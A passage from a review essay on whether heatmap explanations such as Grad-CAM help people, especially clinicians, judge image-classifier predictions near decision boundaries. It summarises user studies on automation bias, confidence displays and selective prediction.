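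The results were better in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The maps also matched the tumours unusually well, with the brightest point on the marked lesion in 91% of cases. But the radiologists had already seen the images once before reading them with the maps, which could account for some of the improvement, and three readers are too few to represent radiologists in general.

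The difference between these studies may depend partly on whether the explanation is right when the prediction is. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations for clinicians, found that explanations improved performance when the explanation and the prediction were both right or both wrong. An inaccurate explanation of a correct prediction made clinicians perform worse.

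Experience also affects how doctors respond to a model's suggestions, even without a heatmap. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors made diagnoses from retinal images before seeing a model's suggestions. When their diagnosis differed from the model's top suggestion, trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. A misleading display for an input near the decision boundary could therefore do more harm among trainees.

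Heatmaps could have benefits other than improving accuracy. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the model's own task miss some of the ways clinicians use AI successfully. A heatmap that only saves time could still be worth having, as long as it doesn't increase errors.

### Why people might misread the maps

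One likely explanation is that people take a bright spot on the main object as confirmation, whether or not the label is right. If a network labels a photograph of a Labrador "golden retriever", a map centred on the dog matches what the viewer sees but doesn't show which breed is correct. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues partly tests this explanation. It included maps from an object detector, which contained no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with them on ImageNet as with Grad-CAM. So people made little use of whatever Grad-CAM revealed about the classifier's response. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask participants why they accepted a label, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

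In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models produced heatmaps that were bright in irrelevant places, and clinicians still followed the models' wrong advice. The clinicians may not have looked closely at the maps, or may not have known what a misplaced bright area meant.

In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, radiologists learned that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap was bright outside the tumour or mostly blue. Judging by colour is risky if the software scales each map to its own maximum, because a mostly blue map then means that the evidence is concentrated in a small area, not that it is weak.

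A second likely explanation is that a heatmap without the margin does not show that the prediction is uncertain. This is true of many displays, as the colour-scaling examples showed. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a model that gave a mammogram with cancer a probability of only 0.087, although its map was bright over the lesion in one view. Someone who saw only the map might think the model had flagged the mammogram.

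The main experiments above don't show whether adding the margin would correct this. Nguyen and colleagues showed the confidence to all their participants, and *HIVE* showed it to none. Rainey and colleagues added the confidence and the diagnosis at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same label and map with or without the margin.

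### Displays for a borderline case

The closest evidence on showing people only the margin comes from the group that saw only a confidence score. When the score was below 0.3, they rejected 79% of the wrong ImageNet labels and accepted 76% of the correct ones. When it was at least 0.8, they accepted 57% of the wrong labels. This is consistent with people treating a low score as a warning, but the low- and high-confidence images also differed in other ways. The experiment didn't test a margin in logits, which most people would find harder to read than a probability. Clinicians may also want a confidence score for each marked area. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), three of the four trainee eye doctors called a confidence score most helpful, and the trainees asked for two or three main points of interest instead of a general heatmap. These are four people's preferences and don't show that either display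 improves decisions.

**Maps for both classes side by side.** In the second task in *HIVE*, people saw maps for four classes and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was correct but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. At these rates, if the network were right half the time, as in a calibrated near tie between two classes, people would average 49%, while accepting the network's answer would give 50%. Two maps might be easier to compare than four, but the task didn't test that.

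People also struggled to tell which class the network had chosen. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, yet people identified that class only 50.4% of the time when the network classified a bird image correctly and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. A shared colour scale may therefore not be enough to show a small margin unless the margin's value appears beside the maps.

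A contrast map should suit this task better, but neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested one. People were more confident with such maps in the user study in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, but that helps only if their confidence is greater for correct labels than for wrong ones. The systematic review describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings also don't show that people made better decisions.

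Nearest examples have the best experimental support for doubtful ImageNet predictions, but near a boundary the competing class is often a similar breed or species. In the Medium set of dog images, people who saw examples scored 50%. Nguyen and colleagues showed examples only from the predicted class. Examples from both classes would let people compare the input with each, but they didn't test this.

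Software can also hide the prediction and leave the decision to the user. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating respiratory failure. The clinicians first worked without AI. One group then saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead them. The table covers only the decisions where the second group saw this message.

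| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions returned unnecessary treatments to their original level, but clinicians still missed more necessary ones than when they worked without AI. The researchers suggest two reasons, both conjectures. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed that it didn't mean that. The predictions still on display may also have drawn attention to other diagnoses. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

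The experiment used no heatmaps, and the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would have to choose using something like the margin. If it hid predictions where a calibrated classifier was nearly tied between two classes, about half of them would be correct. Hiding predictions would then spare users fewer errors for each correct prediction hidden.
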